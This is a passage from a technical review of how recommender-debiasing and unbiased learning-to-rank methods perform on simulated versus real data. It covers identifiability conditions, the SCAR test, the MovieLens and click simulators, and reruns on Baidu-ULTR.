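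### What breaks the tie

To choose between the taste world and the exposure world, a researcher needs information that fixes one of the two factors, or at least how one of them varies.

**Random exposure** sets the propensity by design. If the system shows each item to a random half of users and every user notices what is shown, the click rates are 0.4 and 0.2 in the taste world but 0.25 for both items in the exposure world. Dividing each rate by 0.5 recovers the item's relevance. This works only for the part of the propensity that the system controls. Showing chatbot answers at random would not reveal how many satisfied users never copy anything. This is why researchers who collect random-exposure test sets of ratings also ask users for their opinion.

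**Full labels on a random subsample** determine the relevance instead. If 100 randomly chosen users all say whether they like item A, about 80 will say yes in the taste world and about 50 in the exposure world. Dividing the click rate of 0.4 by the fraction who say yes gives the propensity. The users who answer must also be a random sample, because a survey of volunteers has its own unknown missingness mechanism.

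**Showing the same document at different ranks** helps if the propensity depends on rank alone. Suppose A has always appeared at rank 1 and B at rank 2. If the system moves A to rank 2, its click rate stays at 0.4 in the taste world and falls to 0.2 in the exposure world. A's relevance is the same at both ranks, so the ratio of its click rates equals the ratio of the propensities. The propensity ratio determines relevance up to a common scale, which is enough for ranking. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) gets such comparisons from the logs of several past ranking systems, without an experiment.

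*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for recovering relevance from clicks. It uses a graph in which each rank is a point, and two ranks are joined if some document appears at both for the same query. Relevance is recoverable up to scale if and only if this graph is connected. In one simulation, the ranks fell into two disconnected groups. Three standard methods fitted the click rates almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$, but their relevance estimates had correlations of only 0.58 to 0.83 with true relevance. Adding data for one document at a new rank joined the groups and raised the correlations to at least 0.98.

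More realistic mechanisms make the condition harder to meet. When Chen and colleagues let the propensity depend on the type of search result as well as its rank, the graph for TianGong-ST, a large real log, had 2,900 disconnected parts.

Similar documents can sometimes replace identical ones. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) studies models that add a rank score to a relevance score and convert the sum to a click probability. If documents with features $x_1$ and $x_2$ appear at two different ranks, the unexplained shift between those ranks is at most $2L\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$, where $L$ limits how sharply the relevance score can change with the features. This bound is tighter for more similar documents, but it holds only if relevance changes smoothly.

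**Assuming a functional form** requires no new data. Furmańczyk and colleagues prove that if relevance and propensity are both logistic functions of the features, the click rates determine the two curves, but not which is relevance and which is propensity, because the click rate is their product and swapping them leaves it unchanged. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) resolves this by assuming that the relevance curve's coefficients have the larger sum of absolute values.

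They note that any other norm (measure of the coefficients' overall size) would work as well. But the choice of norm can change which curve is labeled relevance. If the coefficients are (3, 0) for one curve and (2, 2) for the other, the second curve is relevance when judged by the sum, and the first is relevance when judged by the largest single coefficient. Nothing in the log supports either choice, and real users may not follow logistic curves at all.

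### Testing for SCAR

In positive-unlabelled learning, researchers would like to know at least whether the simplest mechanism, SCAR, fits their data. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, by Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, offers a test. Under SCAR, the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, so their features should have the same distribution. The difficulty is that nobody knows which unlabelled examples are positive. The test handles this in five steps:

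1. Take the *class prior*, the share of all examples that are positive, as known. With 1,000 examples, a class prior of 0.4 and 200 labels, there should be 400 positives, half of them labelled.
2. Train a naive classifier to predict which examples have labels. Add the 200 unlabelled examples with the highest scores to the 200 labelled ones, and treat all 400 as the positives.
3. Measure how far the features of the labelled examples differ from those of the estimated positives. One of the four measures on offer, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, compares the distributions one feature at a time and adds up the gaps.
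4. Discard the real labels, give each estimated positive an artificial label with probability 1/2, and measure the difference again. The published experiments repeat this 300 times to find out how large a difference SCAR produces by chance.
5. Reject SCAR if fewer than 5% of the artificial differences are at least as large as the real one.

The test can detect labelling that favours positives with particular features. Teisseyre and colleagues made the chance of a label rise with the first feature in seven real datasets. With a moderate slope, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version rejected SCAR in 24% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset. With a slope twice as steep, it rejected SCAR in 57% to 100%. When SCAR was true, it wrongly rejected it in at most 5% of runs on all seven datasets. Because it tests each feature separately, it would miss a mechanism that changed only how features occur together.

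The test also requires an accurate value for the class prior. If the value is too high, step 2 adds negatives to the estimated positives, and the false alarm rate often exceeds 5%. Estimating the prior without assuming SCAR requires other assumptions, as Teisseyre and colleagues acknowledge.

A test may fail to reject SCAR because the sample is small or the departure from SCAR is slight. Even with unlimited data and the correct class prior, failing to reject SCAR would not prove that it holds. Suppose groups A and B are equally common. In a SCAR world, 80% of A and 40% of B are positive, and every positive has a labeling propensity of 0.5. In a SAR world, 60% of each group is positive, and the labeling propensities are 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. In both worlds, the class prior is 0.6, and 40% of A and 20% of B are labeled. Any test on these data is therefore as likely to accept SCAR in the SAR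 world, where it is false, as in the SCAR world.

With enough data, the published test would reject SCAR in both worlds. Step 2 takes all its extra positives from group A, where the scores are higher, although a third of those examples are negative even in the SCAR world. Group A then makes up 83% of the estimated positives but 67% of the labelled ones. The test is more trustworthy when the features separate positives from negatives almost perfectly, because each positive's relevance is then close to 1, so the labelling rate is close to the propensity and the tie largely disappears.

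### What the author of a simulator knows

Unlike someone working only from a log, a simulator's author knows whether the problem has a solution. *A Semi-Synthetic Dataset Generation Framework for Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (Lyu, Dai and colleagues, 2022) builds its framework around this advantage. It starts with a *missingness graph*, whose arrows show which variables influence one another and which influence whether a value is missing. A target quantity is *identifiable* if, under the graph's assumptions, some procedure would converge on the right answer as the observed data grew.

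The example dataset, CTAR, has 1,000 users, 1,000 films, and tags such as "romantic" that explain why a user likes a film. It contains all three kinds of missing data. Tags from a simulated randomised experiment are MCAR. Ratings are MAR, because the chance that a rating is missing depends only on the film's popularity. Tags that users volunteer are MNAR, because the chance that a tag is missing depends on the user's rating and on the tags themselves.

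MCAR and MAR gaps leave the target identifiable in this framework, while MNAR gaps generally do not. However, *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) explains that suitable independence assumptions can make an MNAR problem solvable. A researcher who knows the graph can tell whether a method failed at a solvable task or faced an impossible one, but on a real log the two failures can look the same.

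This knowledge depends on the graph being right. Before building CTAR, Lyu and colleagues surveyed 552 people and found that they tended to rate and tag the films they liked. That suggests that real ratings are MNAR, but in CTAR, whether a rating is missing depends only on popularity. The ratings in CTAR are identifiable because Lyu and colleagues left out the influence of liking a film on whether people rate it.

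## Recommender debiasing on simulated and on randomly collected ratings

Recommender research is a good place to check whether semi-synthetic results carry over to real data, because it has a standard simulator and a few real datasets in which the system, not the user, picked some of the rated items. Several papers test the same methods on both. The methods often rank in the same order on real data as in simulation, but their gains over the naive method tend to be modest on real data, and a few do worse than it.

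### The MovieLens simulator

Most of these simulations are based on the one that Schnabel and colleagues built on MovieLens-100K, a set of 100,000 star ratings from a film recommendation service. Its procedure has five steps, and each involves a choice that can help one method more than another.

1. Complete the table. The data cover 944 users and 1,683 films, so about 94% of the cells are empty, and matrix factorization fills them. Schnabel and colleagues chose its settings by checking predictions against a held-out tenth of the ratings. Users had chosen to rate those films too, so the check says little about the films they avoided. The choice of completion model also favours factorization methods.
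2. Adjust the ratings. The re-sorting described earlier hands out stars in proportions from a 2009 paper by Benjamin Marlin and Richard Zemel. Schnabel and colleagues' published errors imply that only about 2.6% of cells get five stars, and more than half get one. Such a harsh distribution gives the next step a lot of low ratings to hide, which hurts the naive method.
3. Set the propensities. The rule is the one given earlier: $k$ for four or five stars and $k\alpha^{4-r}$ for a lower rating $r$. At the main setting, $\alpha = 0.25$, each star below four divides the propensity by four. Nothing else matters to this rule, so a method that corrects for popularity or for how active a user is has nothing to work with.
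4. Choose $k$ so that the log reveals 5% of the table on average. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the published errors put $k$ at about 0.34. A five-star film then has about one chance in three of a rating, and a one-star film about one in 190. A sparser log would make the IPS weights noisier and so favour the naive method.
5. Supply the propensities. IPS receives the exact values, except in the robustness test described earlier.

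Besides estimating errors, Schnabel and colleagues trained matrix factorization models with and without propensity weights. Over 30 runs, the weighted models consistently had a lower mean squared error. Estimated propensities sometimes gave better error estimates than the exact ones. This happens because weights fitted to a sample can also correct for chance imbalances in it, a known effect.

Later papers use the same basic procedure with different details. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *TDR-CL*, use a propensity rule of the same shape, with viewers equally likely to rate four-star and five-star films. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, call the completed table's rating distribution "unrealistic" and reassign the ratings to match proportions they choose. Under their rule, viewers are more likely to rate a five-star film than a four-star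 one, and equally likely to rate one-star and two-star films. Both papers then replace the five star levels with probabilities of a "like", from 0.1 to 0.9, and use these to draw each like or dislike at random.

### Six fixed sets of predictions

Much of this work scores an estimator without training a recommender at all. The researcher writes down a set of predictions, computes its true error from the full table, and checks how close each method's estimate comes when it sees only the simulated log. Schnabel and colleagues used five such sets. The two later papers use six:

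| Name | Predicted probability of a like |
|---|---|
| ONE | Correct, except that some true 0.1s become 0.9 (as many as there are true 0.9s) |
| THREE | The same, but with 0.3s |
| FIVE | The same, but with 0.5s |
| ROTATE | 0.2 too low, except that 0.1 becomes 0.9 |
| SKEW | A random draw around the true value, with more spread for low values |
| CRS (coarse) | 0.2 if the true value is at most 0.6, otherwise 0.6 |

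The score is the *relative error*, the distance between the estimated and the true loss as a share of the true loss:

$$\text{RE} = \frac{|L_{\text{true}} - L_{\text{estimated}}|}{L_{\text{true}}}.$$

An estimate of 0.45 for a true loss of 0.50 has a relative error of 0.10.

In these sets, the naive estimate is biased because the size of an error and the propensity both depend on the true rating. Its bias is roughly the covariance between propensity and error, divided by the mean propensity. If errors were uncorrelated with propensities, the naive estimate would have almost no bias, however skewed the log was.

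ONE is the extreme case because all its mistakes fall where the log has the fewest ratings. Its original version, the set mentioned earlier, turns one-star films into five-star ones and has a true error of 0.102 but a naive estimate of 0.011. A companion set that turns the same number of four-star films into five-star ones has a true error of only 0.026 but a naive estimate of 0.173. The naive method therefore ranks the set with about four times the true error as the better one.

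The naive method's relative error on ONE varies widely between simulators. It is 0.89 in the original experiment, 0.07 in that of Li, Lyu and colleagues, and 0.24 in that of Li, Zheng and colleagues, who also flip some labels. One reason is that the later simulators draw likes at random, so even perfect predictions have a sizeable loss, which enlarges the denominator of the relative error.

A low relative error also doesn't guarantee a good recommender. Training searches through a huge number of possible predictions and can settle on some whose error the estimator understates, and six hand-made sets barely test for this. A high relative error may be harmless, because an estimator that is 10% too low on every set still identifies the best one.

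### The version for clicks

Saito and colleagues adapted the simulator to clicks. Their two factorizations predict $\hat R$, a user's star rating for a film, and $\hat O$, the probability that the original data contain that rating. The simulator turns these into a relevance $\gamma$ and an exposure $\theta$:

$$\gamma = \sigma(\hat R - 5), \qquad \theta = \hat O^{\,p}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which converts any number into a probability. The constant 5 makes relevant films rare. A film with a predicted rating of five stars is relevant with probability 0.5, and one with a predicted rating of one star is relevant with probability 0.02.

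Modeling exposure with a factorization assumes that a short list of numbers for each user and film captures which films each user sees. It also treats every missing rating in MovieLens as a possible lack of exposure, although people watch many films that they never rate.

The power $p$ sets the strength of the bias. For two pairs with $\hat O$ of 0.36 and 0.04, the exposures are 0.6 and 0.2 at $p = 0.5$, a ratio of 3, and 0.13 and 0.0016 at $p = 2$, a ratio of 81. Raising $p$ also leaves far fewer clicks to learn from, so a method may fail at high $p$ because of the bias, the shortage of data, or both.

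Saito and colleagues tried five values of $p$ from 0.5 to 4. The factorization trained with propensity weights beat the naive one at every value. It came close to a factorization trained on the true relevance when $p$ was 0.5, but its advantage over the naive one was small when $p$ was 4.

Their real-data test used a much simpler propensity, which was the same for every user. They divided each song's click count by that of the most popular song and took the square root, so a song with a quarter of the top song's clicks got 0.5. A song may be popular because people like it, so this estimate of exposure also partly reflects relevance. Even so, the method raised DCG@5, a score that rewards putting liked songs near the top of a list of five, by 20.4% over the stronger of two established click models. On rare songs the gain was 11.8%, but the same click model scored higher when only the top recommendation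 counted. Saito and colleagues suggest that one propensity per song may be too simple, since some users are much more active than others.

### Yahoo! R3, Coat and KuaiRec

Three real datasets recur in this literature.

| Dataset | Items users chose | Items for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 311,704 ratings of 1,000 songs by 15,400 users | 54,000 ratings: 5,400 of the users rated 10 random songs each |
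| Coat | 6,960 ratings: 290 people rated 24 of 300 coats each | 4,640 ratings: the same people rated 16 random coats each |
| KuaiRec | – | 4,676,570 viewing records for 1,411 users and 3,327 videos, or 99.6% of all pairs |

Yahoo! R3 comes from a song recommendation service. Its 5,400 test users are about a third of the users in the training data, and they are not necessarily a random sample of those users, even though the songs they rated were chosen at random. Each rated only ten songs, so a ranking score measures how well a method orders ten songs, whereas the real service has to choose from a thousand.

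Schnabel and colleagues collected Coat by asking paid online workers to find the coat they most wanted to buy in a simple web shop. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This gives a clean comparison between chosen and random items for the same people. But the workers weren't spending their own money, and they all gave the same number of ratings, which removes the differences in activity found on real sites. The dataset is also small enough for chance to affect the results.

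KuaiRec covers nearly every user-video pair, so it avoids sampling items. Its label is the share of a video that the user watched, and Li, Zheng and colleagues count a share of at least 1 as positive. This measures behaviour rather than opinion, and people may finish a dull short video more often than a good long one. A full table also has no missing entries, so a debiasing test needs a biased training set, taken from another log or generated by a rule that the researcher writes.

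Even when exposure is random, researchers choose which ratings count as relevant. On Yahoo! R3, Saito and colleagues require at least four stars and Li, Zheng and colleagues at least three, so a three-star song is relevant only in the second paper.

### Methods that use some of the random ratings

Some methods also use random ratings to estimate their propensities. Schnabel and colleagues did this on Yahoo! R3 with Naive Bayes, which applies Bayes' rule to each star level $r$:

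$$P(\text{rated} \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid \text{rated})\,P(\text{rated})}{P(r)}.$$

Suppose users rate 5% of all user-item pairs, and one-star ratings make up 10% of the log but 50% of a random sample. The propensity of a one-star pair is then 0.10 × 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.01, so each one-star rating in the log gets a weight of 100. Both terms in the numerator can be computed from the log, but the denominator $P(r)$, the share of $r$-star ratings among all pairs, cannot. Schnabel and colleagues estimated it from 5% of the random ratings, or about 2,700, and tested on the rest.

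On Yahoo! R3, Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities using a sample of randomly collected ratings, which an ordinary log does not have. IPS had a mean squared error of 0.989, 48% below the naive method's 1.891. On Coat, they used no random ratings for the propensities and instead fitted a logistic regression to features such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour. There, IPS lowered the error by only 9%, from 1.202 to 1.093.

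The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show how much the random ratings contributed. They could well have contributed a lot, because they show how low users rate songs they did not choose. A method can reduce its squared error just by lowering all its predictions to match, without ranking songs any better. A fairer baseline would be a naive factorization with its predictions shifted to have the same average as those 2,700 ratings.

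### Simulated and real gains side by side

Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct comparison in *A Generalized Doubly Robust Learning Framework for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Prediction*, because they train recommenders on both kinds of data. They use the click simulator for purchase prediction, where a simulated click reveals whether the user would buy. They use bias strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2.

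The next table shows each method's gain over the naive method. Besides IPS and the basic doubly robust method (DR), it includes these:

- EIB fills in the missing errors with guesses and uses no propensities in its estimate.
- DR-JL trains the recommender and the error-guessing model in turns.
- MRDR, DR-BIAS and DR-MSE change how DR trains its error-guessing model, to reduce variance, bias or a mix of the two.
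- TDR uses the propensities to adjust DR's guesses.
- The OME methods also correct for labels that are wrong.

AUC is the probability that a model scores a random liked item above a random disliked one. The table shows changes in AUC in hundredths. For the two papers with six prediction sets, the simulated column instead shows the change in relative error averaged over the sets, so a negative number there is an improvement.

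| Paper | Method | Simulated data | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabel and colleagues | IPS | Lower squared error throughout | Squared error −9% | Squared error −48% | – |
| Dai and colleagues | IPS | AUC +0.7, −0.8, −0.2 | DCG@2 −2.5% | DCG@2 +0.6% | – |
| | DR-JL | AUC +0.7, −0.6, +4.2 | +1.8% | +2.4% | – |
| | MRDR | AUC +0.9, +0.3, +2.8 | +2.2% | +2.8% | – |
| | DR-BIAS | AUC +1.0, +1.9, +7.9 | +5.0% | +3.2% | – |
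| | DR-MSE | AUC +1.1, +2.0, +8.1 | +5.5% | +3.5% | – |
| Li, Lyu and colleagues | IPS | Relative error −50% | AUC −0.1 | AUC +0.3 | – |
| | DR | −77% | −0.2 | +0.7 | – |
| | TDR | −87% | +0.6 | +2.5 | – |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | EIB | Relative error +101% | AUC +0.2 | AUC +1.6 | AUC +2.0 |
| | IPS | −18% | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| | DR | −29% | +1.4 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| | TDR | −35% | +1.9 | +2.5 | +2.9 |
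| | OME-EIB | +98% | +0.8 | +3.2 | +4.6 |
| | OME-IPS | −52% | +1.7 | +3.2 | +5.0 |
| | OME-DR | −64% | +3.2 | +3.9 | +4.1 |

The simulations reproduce much of the ranking of methods found on real data. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, all six methods, including the naive one, rank in the same order at the mildest simulated bias as on Yahoo! R3. On Coat, the only change is that IPS drops below the naive method. IPS also fell behind in the simulation at the middle bias strength, and Dai and colleagues attribute both results to the high variance of its weights. However, the loss on Coat is smaller than the spread between runs, so it may be due to chance. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' simulation, IPS, DR and TDR rank in the same order as they do by AUC on all three real datasets.

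Other rankings from the simulation do not hold on real data, and EIB is the clearest case. Its simulated relative error is twice that of the naive method, yet it beats the naive method in AUC on every real dataset and beats IPS on KuaiRec. OME-EIB does almost as badly in the simulation but has the best NDCG@5, a normalised form of DCG@5, of any method on Coat. One possible explanation is that relative error rises when an estimate is at the wrong level, while training only requires the estimate to show which predictions are better. OME-DR also beats OME-IPS in the simulation but loses to it on KuaiRec.

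Whether debiasing appears to work sometimes depends on the measure, so a researcher could truthfully report success or failure on the same data by choosing which measure to report. In Li, Lyu and colleagues' results on Coat, IPS and DR don't improve AUC, but they raise NDCG@5 from 0.591 to 0.617 and 0.621. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' results on KuaiRec, IPS improves AUC but lowers NDCG@50 from 0.652 to 0.642. On Yahoo! R3, the NDCG@5 of IPS, DR and TDR is within 0.003 of the naive method's.

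Li, Zheng and colleagues' tests on real data are also partly simulated, because they set the same rates of wrong labels as in the simulation, 20% for likes and 10% for dislikes. Their OME methods assume errors of exactly this form, so part of the methods' advantage comes from a rule the researchers chose.

Dai and colleagues also tested their methods on a large advertising log. They trained on about 740 million ad displays from seven days and tested on the next day. DR-MSE again came first, with a purchase AUC of 82.07%, compared with 81.65% for a model with no propensity correction. Unlike on Coat and Yahoo! R3, an IPS method beat DR-JL and MRDR. This is useful evidence for a company that wants to predict purchases among people who click. But the test clicks arose in the same way as the training clicks, so the result doesn't show that any method removed the selection bias.

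### The propensities change between the two tests

In the two papers with six prediction sets, the simulated and real versions of IPS use the same formula with very different inputs. The simulated propensity depends on the rating itself, and IPS is given the true propensity with some noise. Li, Lyu and colleagues use the blend described earlier, with $\beta$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because $\beta$ averages one half, the halving of the error in the table again follows from the noise formula.

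Such values are not available for the real data. Li, Zheng and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts which pairs have a rating from the identity of the user and the item. Li, Lyu and colleagues do something similar for their own methods. Neither model includes the rating, so neither can represent the simulator's rule directly. These models can capture that a song is unpopular, but not that a particular user skipped it out of dislike. A simulation in which IPS used propensities estimated this way would be a better guide to the real test.

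The simulated noise pulls every propensity towards the average, but real errors may also go in the opposite direction. Kweon and Yu argue that the usual propensity models are overconfident, which pushes estimates towards the extremes and can give a few ratings very large weights. On Yahoo! R3, they found that both popularity formulas and neural networks produced poorly calibrated propensities. For instance, among pairs with an estimate of 0.2, the share with a rating was not close to 20%.

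However, better calibration alone would not be enough. A model that gives every pair the average propensity is perfectly calibrated, but weighting by its propensities reproduces the naive estimate.

### Baselines and reruns

The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. Schnabel and colleagues' comparison was fair in some respects, since they tuned the weighted and unweighted factorizations over the same settings by cross-validation and reported the best test-set result for two Bayesian competitors. But their naive factorization was weak by the standards of the time. Its squared error on Yahoo! R3 was 1.891, while an earlier model by Marlin and Zemel had a published error of 1.115. The improvement from IPS is 48% over the naive factorization but 11% over the earlier model. On mean absolute error, the earlier model was slightly better than IPS, at 0.770 against 0.810.

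Every comparison in the table comes from a paper that proposes one of the methods in it, so the nearest thing to an independent check is how a method performs as a baseline in someone else's paper. In experiments by Li, Lyu and colleagues, IPS lowered the squared error by 2.4% on Coat and made almost no difference on Yahoo! R3 (0.2496 against 0.2494). These figures use like/dislike labels, so they are not a strict replication of the original 9% and 48%. Researchers who propose a new method also have little incentive to tune an old one well.

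DR-MSE also did less well in a later test. It had the best DCG@2 on both Coat and Yahoo! R3 in the paper that introduced it. Two years later, Li, Zheng and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, reran it with wrong labels added, tuning the learning rate, batch size, model size and regularisation strength. On Coat, DR-MSE still had the highest NDCG@5 of the existing methods, at 0.557. But its AUC was 0.631, slightly below the 0.633 of plain DR, which it was designed to improve on, and on KuaiRec it scored 0.653 against 0.665 for DR-BIAS.

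## Learning to rank from simulated and real clicks

A search engine has to put the documents that best answer a query at the top of the page. *Learning to rank* means training a model to do this, either on relevance grades from paid experts or on users' clicks. Clicks cost almost nothing, but a document's position affects how many it gets. *Unbiased learning to rank* methods correct for this. Researchers have tested most of them on simulated clicks, where they do very well. The corrections also helped in two early tests on real clicks, but they made almost no difference on the largest public click log of its time.

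### The standard simulator

Most click simulators follow the one built by Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*. It starts from a public Yahoo dataset in which experts graded documents from 0 to 4 for each query, and it has five steps:

1. Count grades of 3 and 4 as relevant and the rest as irrelevant.
2. Train an initial ranker on 1% of the expert labels. It stands in for the search engine that collects the clicks.
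3. Draw a query, rank its documents with the initial ranker, and flip a weighted coin for each document to decide whether the user examines it.
4. Flip another coin for each examined document to decide whether the user clicks it.
5. Store each click with its propensity, train the methods on the clicks, and score them against expert labels for other queries.

Step 3 uses the position-based click model, in which the chance of examination depends on the rank $r$ alone:

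$$p_r = \left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^{\eta}.$$

The parameter $\eta$ sets the strength of the bias. Step 4 adds noise. A user who examines a document clicks it with probability $\epsilon_+$ if it is relevant and $\epsilon_-$ if it is not.

With the default settings of $\eta = 1$, $\epsilon_+ = 1$ and $\epsilon_- = 0.1$, simulated users always examine the first result, but examine the second only 50% of the time and the tenth 10% of the time. They click every relevant document they examine and 10% of the irrelevant ones. About a third of all clicks are on irrelevant documents.

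### How the correction inverts the simulator

The method under test weights each click by $1/p_r$, which exactly undoes step 3. In 100 searches for the same query at the default settings, a relevant document at rank 10 gets about 10 clicks, and so does an irrelevant document at rank 1. The naive method therefore scores them about the same. With the weights, the relevant document's clicks count for about 100 and the irrelevant document's for about 10.

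In general, if $R$ is 1 for a relevant document and 0 for an irrelevant one, the expected weighted clicks per search are

$$\frac{1}{p_r}\cdot p_r\left[\epsilon_+ R + \epsilon_-(1-R)\right] = \epsilon_- + (\epsilon_+ - \epsilon_-)R .$$

The rank has dropped out, and the noise leaves a constant $\epsilon_-$ for every document. The method looks for the order that gives relevant documents the smallest total rank. Because the ranks of all documents add up to the same total in any order, the constant does not affect which order is best. Joachims and colleagues use this to prove that, with enough clicks, the method finds the best ranking despite the noise.

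The proof assumes that examination depends only on rank and that the noise does not depend on rank. The simulator satisfies both assumptions by construction. The method also receives the exact values of $p_r$.

Under these conditions, the weighted method performed almost as well as a model trained on all the expert labels without noise. The naive method barely improved with more clicks, because extra data does not remove bias. It outperformed the weighted method when clicks were scarce, because a few large weights then made the weighted method erratic. Capping the weights reduced this problem.

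Joachims and colleagues also tested the method with wrong propensities, generating clicks with $\eta = 1$ but computing the weights with other values. The method still beat the naive one when it overestimated the small propensities, but underestimating them could harm performance. The wrong propensities, like the true ones, depended only on rank, though, so they still had the right form, as in Schnabel and colleagues' robustness test.

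### Two real tests in which debiasing helped

The same paper includes a test on a live search engine for scientific articles. For a week, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result with one from a random rank among the first 21 and compared the top result's click rates at the different ranks. The propensities they derived fell to about 0.12, whereas the simulator's default formula gives 0.05 at rank 21. They then trained a weighted and a naive model on about 7,200 clicks collected over 21 days.

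Each comparison merged two models' results into one list and recorded which model's results users clicked. The weighted model beat the naive one on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Against the engine's own hand-built ranker, it won on 87, lost on 48 and tied on 83. This is good evidence for the correction because the weighted and naive models differ only in the weights, the propensities came from an experiment on the same engine, and the clicks came from real users. However, the test covered a single, fairly small engine whose hand-built ranker left room for improvement.

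The second test used a commercial web search engine. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (Ai, Bi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Dual Learning Algorithm (DLA), which needs no swapping experiment. DLA trains a ranking model and a propensity model together, using the current propensities to correct the clicks for the ranking model and the current relevance scores to correct them for the propensity model. It still relies on the position-based model.

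Ai and colleagues first tested DLA on simulated clicks. They took the examination probabilities from an eye-tracking study and made the chance of a click increase with the expert grade. On nDCG@10, a ranking score with a maximum of 1, the network scored 0.704 when trained on uncorrected clicks, 0.729 with DLA, and 0.740 when trained on expert labels.

In one simulation that bears on the later results, they measured the propensities under one strength of bias and then trained on clicks with weaker bias. IPS did worse than no correction because it corrected for more bias than there was.

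The test on real clicks used 3.3 million search sessions covering 3,449 queries, and professional assessors graded documents for another 100 queries. DLA scored 0.421 and the uncorrected model 0.358, a gain of 18%, far more than in the simulation. A rival approach first estimated relevance with a click model in which users read down the page and may stop once satisfied. It scored 0.419, so DLA barely beat it on this measure, though DLA's lead was larger for the top result alone. The main weakness is that the test set has only 100 queries, so a few unusual ones can move the average.

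### Baidu's log

Zou, Mao and colleagues (2022) made a much larger test possible by releasing Baidu-ULTR, described in *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank*. The dataset contains 1.2 billion search sessions from Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine, and expert grades for 397,572 query–document pairs across 7,008 queries. They released it partly because researchers had been simulating clicks under the same assumptions about user behaviour that their proposed methods relied on.

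They measured performance with discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{G_i}{\log_2(i+1)} .$$

$G_i$ is the gain from the document at rank $i$. The published scores are consistent with the common choice of $2^y - 1$ for a document with grade $y$, so a grade of 2 gives a gain of 3 and a grade of 4 gives a gain of 15. The divisor is 1 at the first rank, 2 at the third and about 3.5 at the tenth, so good documents count for more near the top.

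Zou and colleagues compared a naive model with four corrections, all based on position. The naive model scored 6.17 and IPS 6.19. DLA did best with 6.24, 1% above the naive model. On frequent queries DLA's gain was larger, from 8.81 to 9.15, but on rare queries DLA scored slightly below the naive model. They suggest that clicks on a good search engine may not have the simple, strong bias of simulated clicks, so the methods may correct too much.

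A more basic problem with their comparison is that all five models ranked worse than chance, so the differences between them are very weak evidence about debiasing. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) shuffled the graded documents at random and got a DCG@10 of about 6.69, higher than any of the models. They also learned that the IPS weights came from a software library's preset values, not from Baidu's data. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as a box of related searches.

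### The 2024 rerun

Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated the position bias from Baidu's clicks and repeated the comparison in two ways.

First, they trained six language models from scratch to score a document's text against a query. Training each one on 512 million documents made tuning impractical, so they used default settings. Some models used a *pointwise* loss, which treats the click on each document as a separate prediction. Others used a *listwise* loss, which compares the documents on the same results page. The *two-tower* model described earlier adds a rank score to a relevance score but ranks documents by the relevance score alone.

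| Training loss | Correction | DCG@10 | Click prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None (naive) | 7.25 | 0.227 |
| | Two-tower | 7.46 | 0.218 |
| | IPS | 6.30 | 0.222 |
| Listwise | None (naive) | 8.48 | – |
| | IPS | 7.45 | – |
| | DLA | 7.80 | – |
| No training | Random order | 6.69 | – |
| | BM25 | 9.54 | – |

The two-tower correction helped a little, while IPS and DLA made performance considerably worse. The best click-trained model used no correction. With only one run per model, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

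The table also shows how easily a researcher could credit debiasing with a gain that comes from the loss. DLA scored 7.80 and the pointwise naive model 7.25, but the naive model with the same kind of loss as DLA scored 8.48. The same issue arose in a shared task on about a million Baidu sessions, which Niu, Mao and colleagues describe in *Overview of the NTCIR-17 Unbiased Learning to Rank Evaluation 2 (ULTRE-2) Task*. According to Hager and colleagues, DLA beat the pointwise baselines there but was only marginally better than the listwise ones.

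Second, Hager and colleagues trained *reranking* networks on fixed features of each document. The networks were small enough to tune and to run five times. Some received a language model's output, and others received classic word-matching scores. A third loss, LambdaRank, gives the most weight to the mistakes that would change the ranking score most.

| Loss | Language-model features: naive | Corrected | Word-matching features: naive | Corrected |
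|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 7.55 | 7.44 to 7.66 | 6.76 | 6.70 to 6.73 |
| Listwise | 7.84 | 7.89 | 7.44 | 7.51 to 7.52 |
| LambdaRank | 8.23 | 8.22 | 7.81 | 7.76 |

No correction changed the score by more than 0.11, while switching from a pointwise loss to LambdaRank raised it by 0.7 to 1.1. This experiment is the more trustworthy of the two, and it supports Zou and colleagues' conclusion, which their own models were too weak to support.

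Two further results are harder to explain. The pointwise corrections all predicted clicks better than the naive model, but this did not improve their agreement with the experts. And BM25, a decades-old formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words and needs no training, beat every model trained on clicks. BM25 was one of the word-matching features given to the networks, so they could have matched it by copying that input, but training on clicks led them to rank documents differently.

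### Whether there was a bias to correct

Hager and colleagues consider six explanations for the failure. The simplest is that Baidu's users have **no position bias**. The researchers reject this because click rates fall steeply with rank and four estimation methods found a similar, strong bias. They also doubt that **a lack of identifiability**, the problem described earlier that arises when documents rarely change rank, caused the failure. Four methods would be unlikely to give similar estimates if the data did not determine one.

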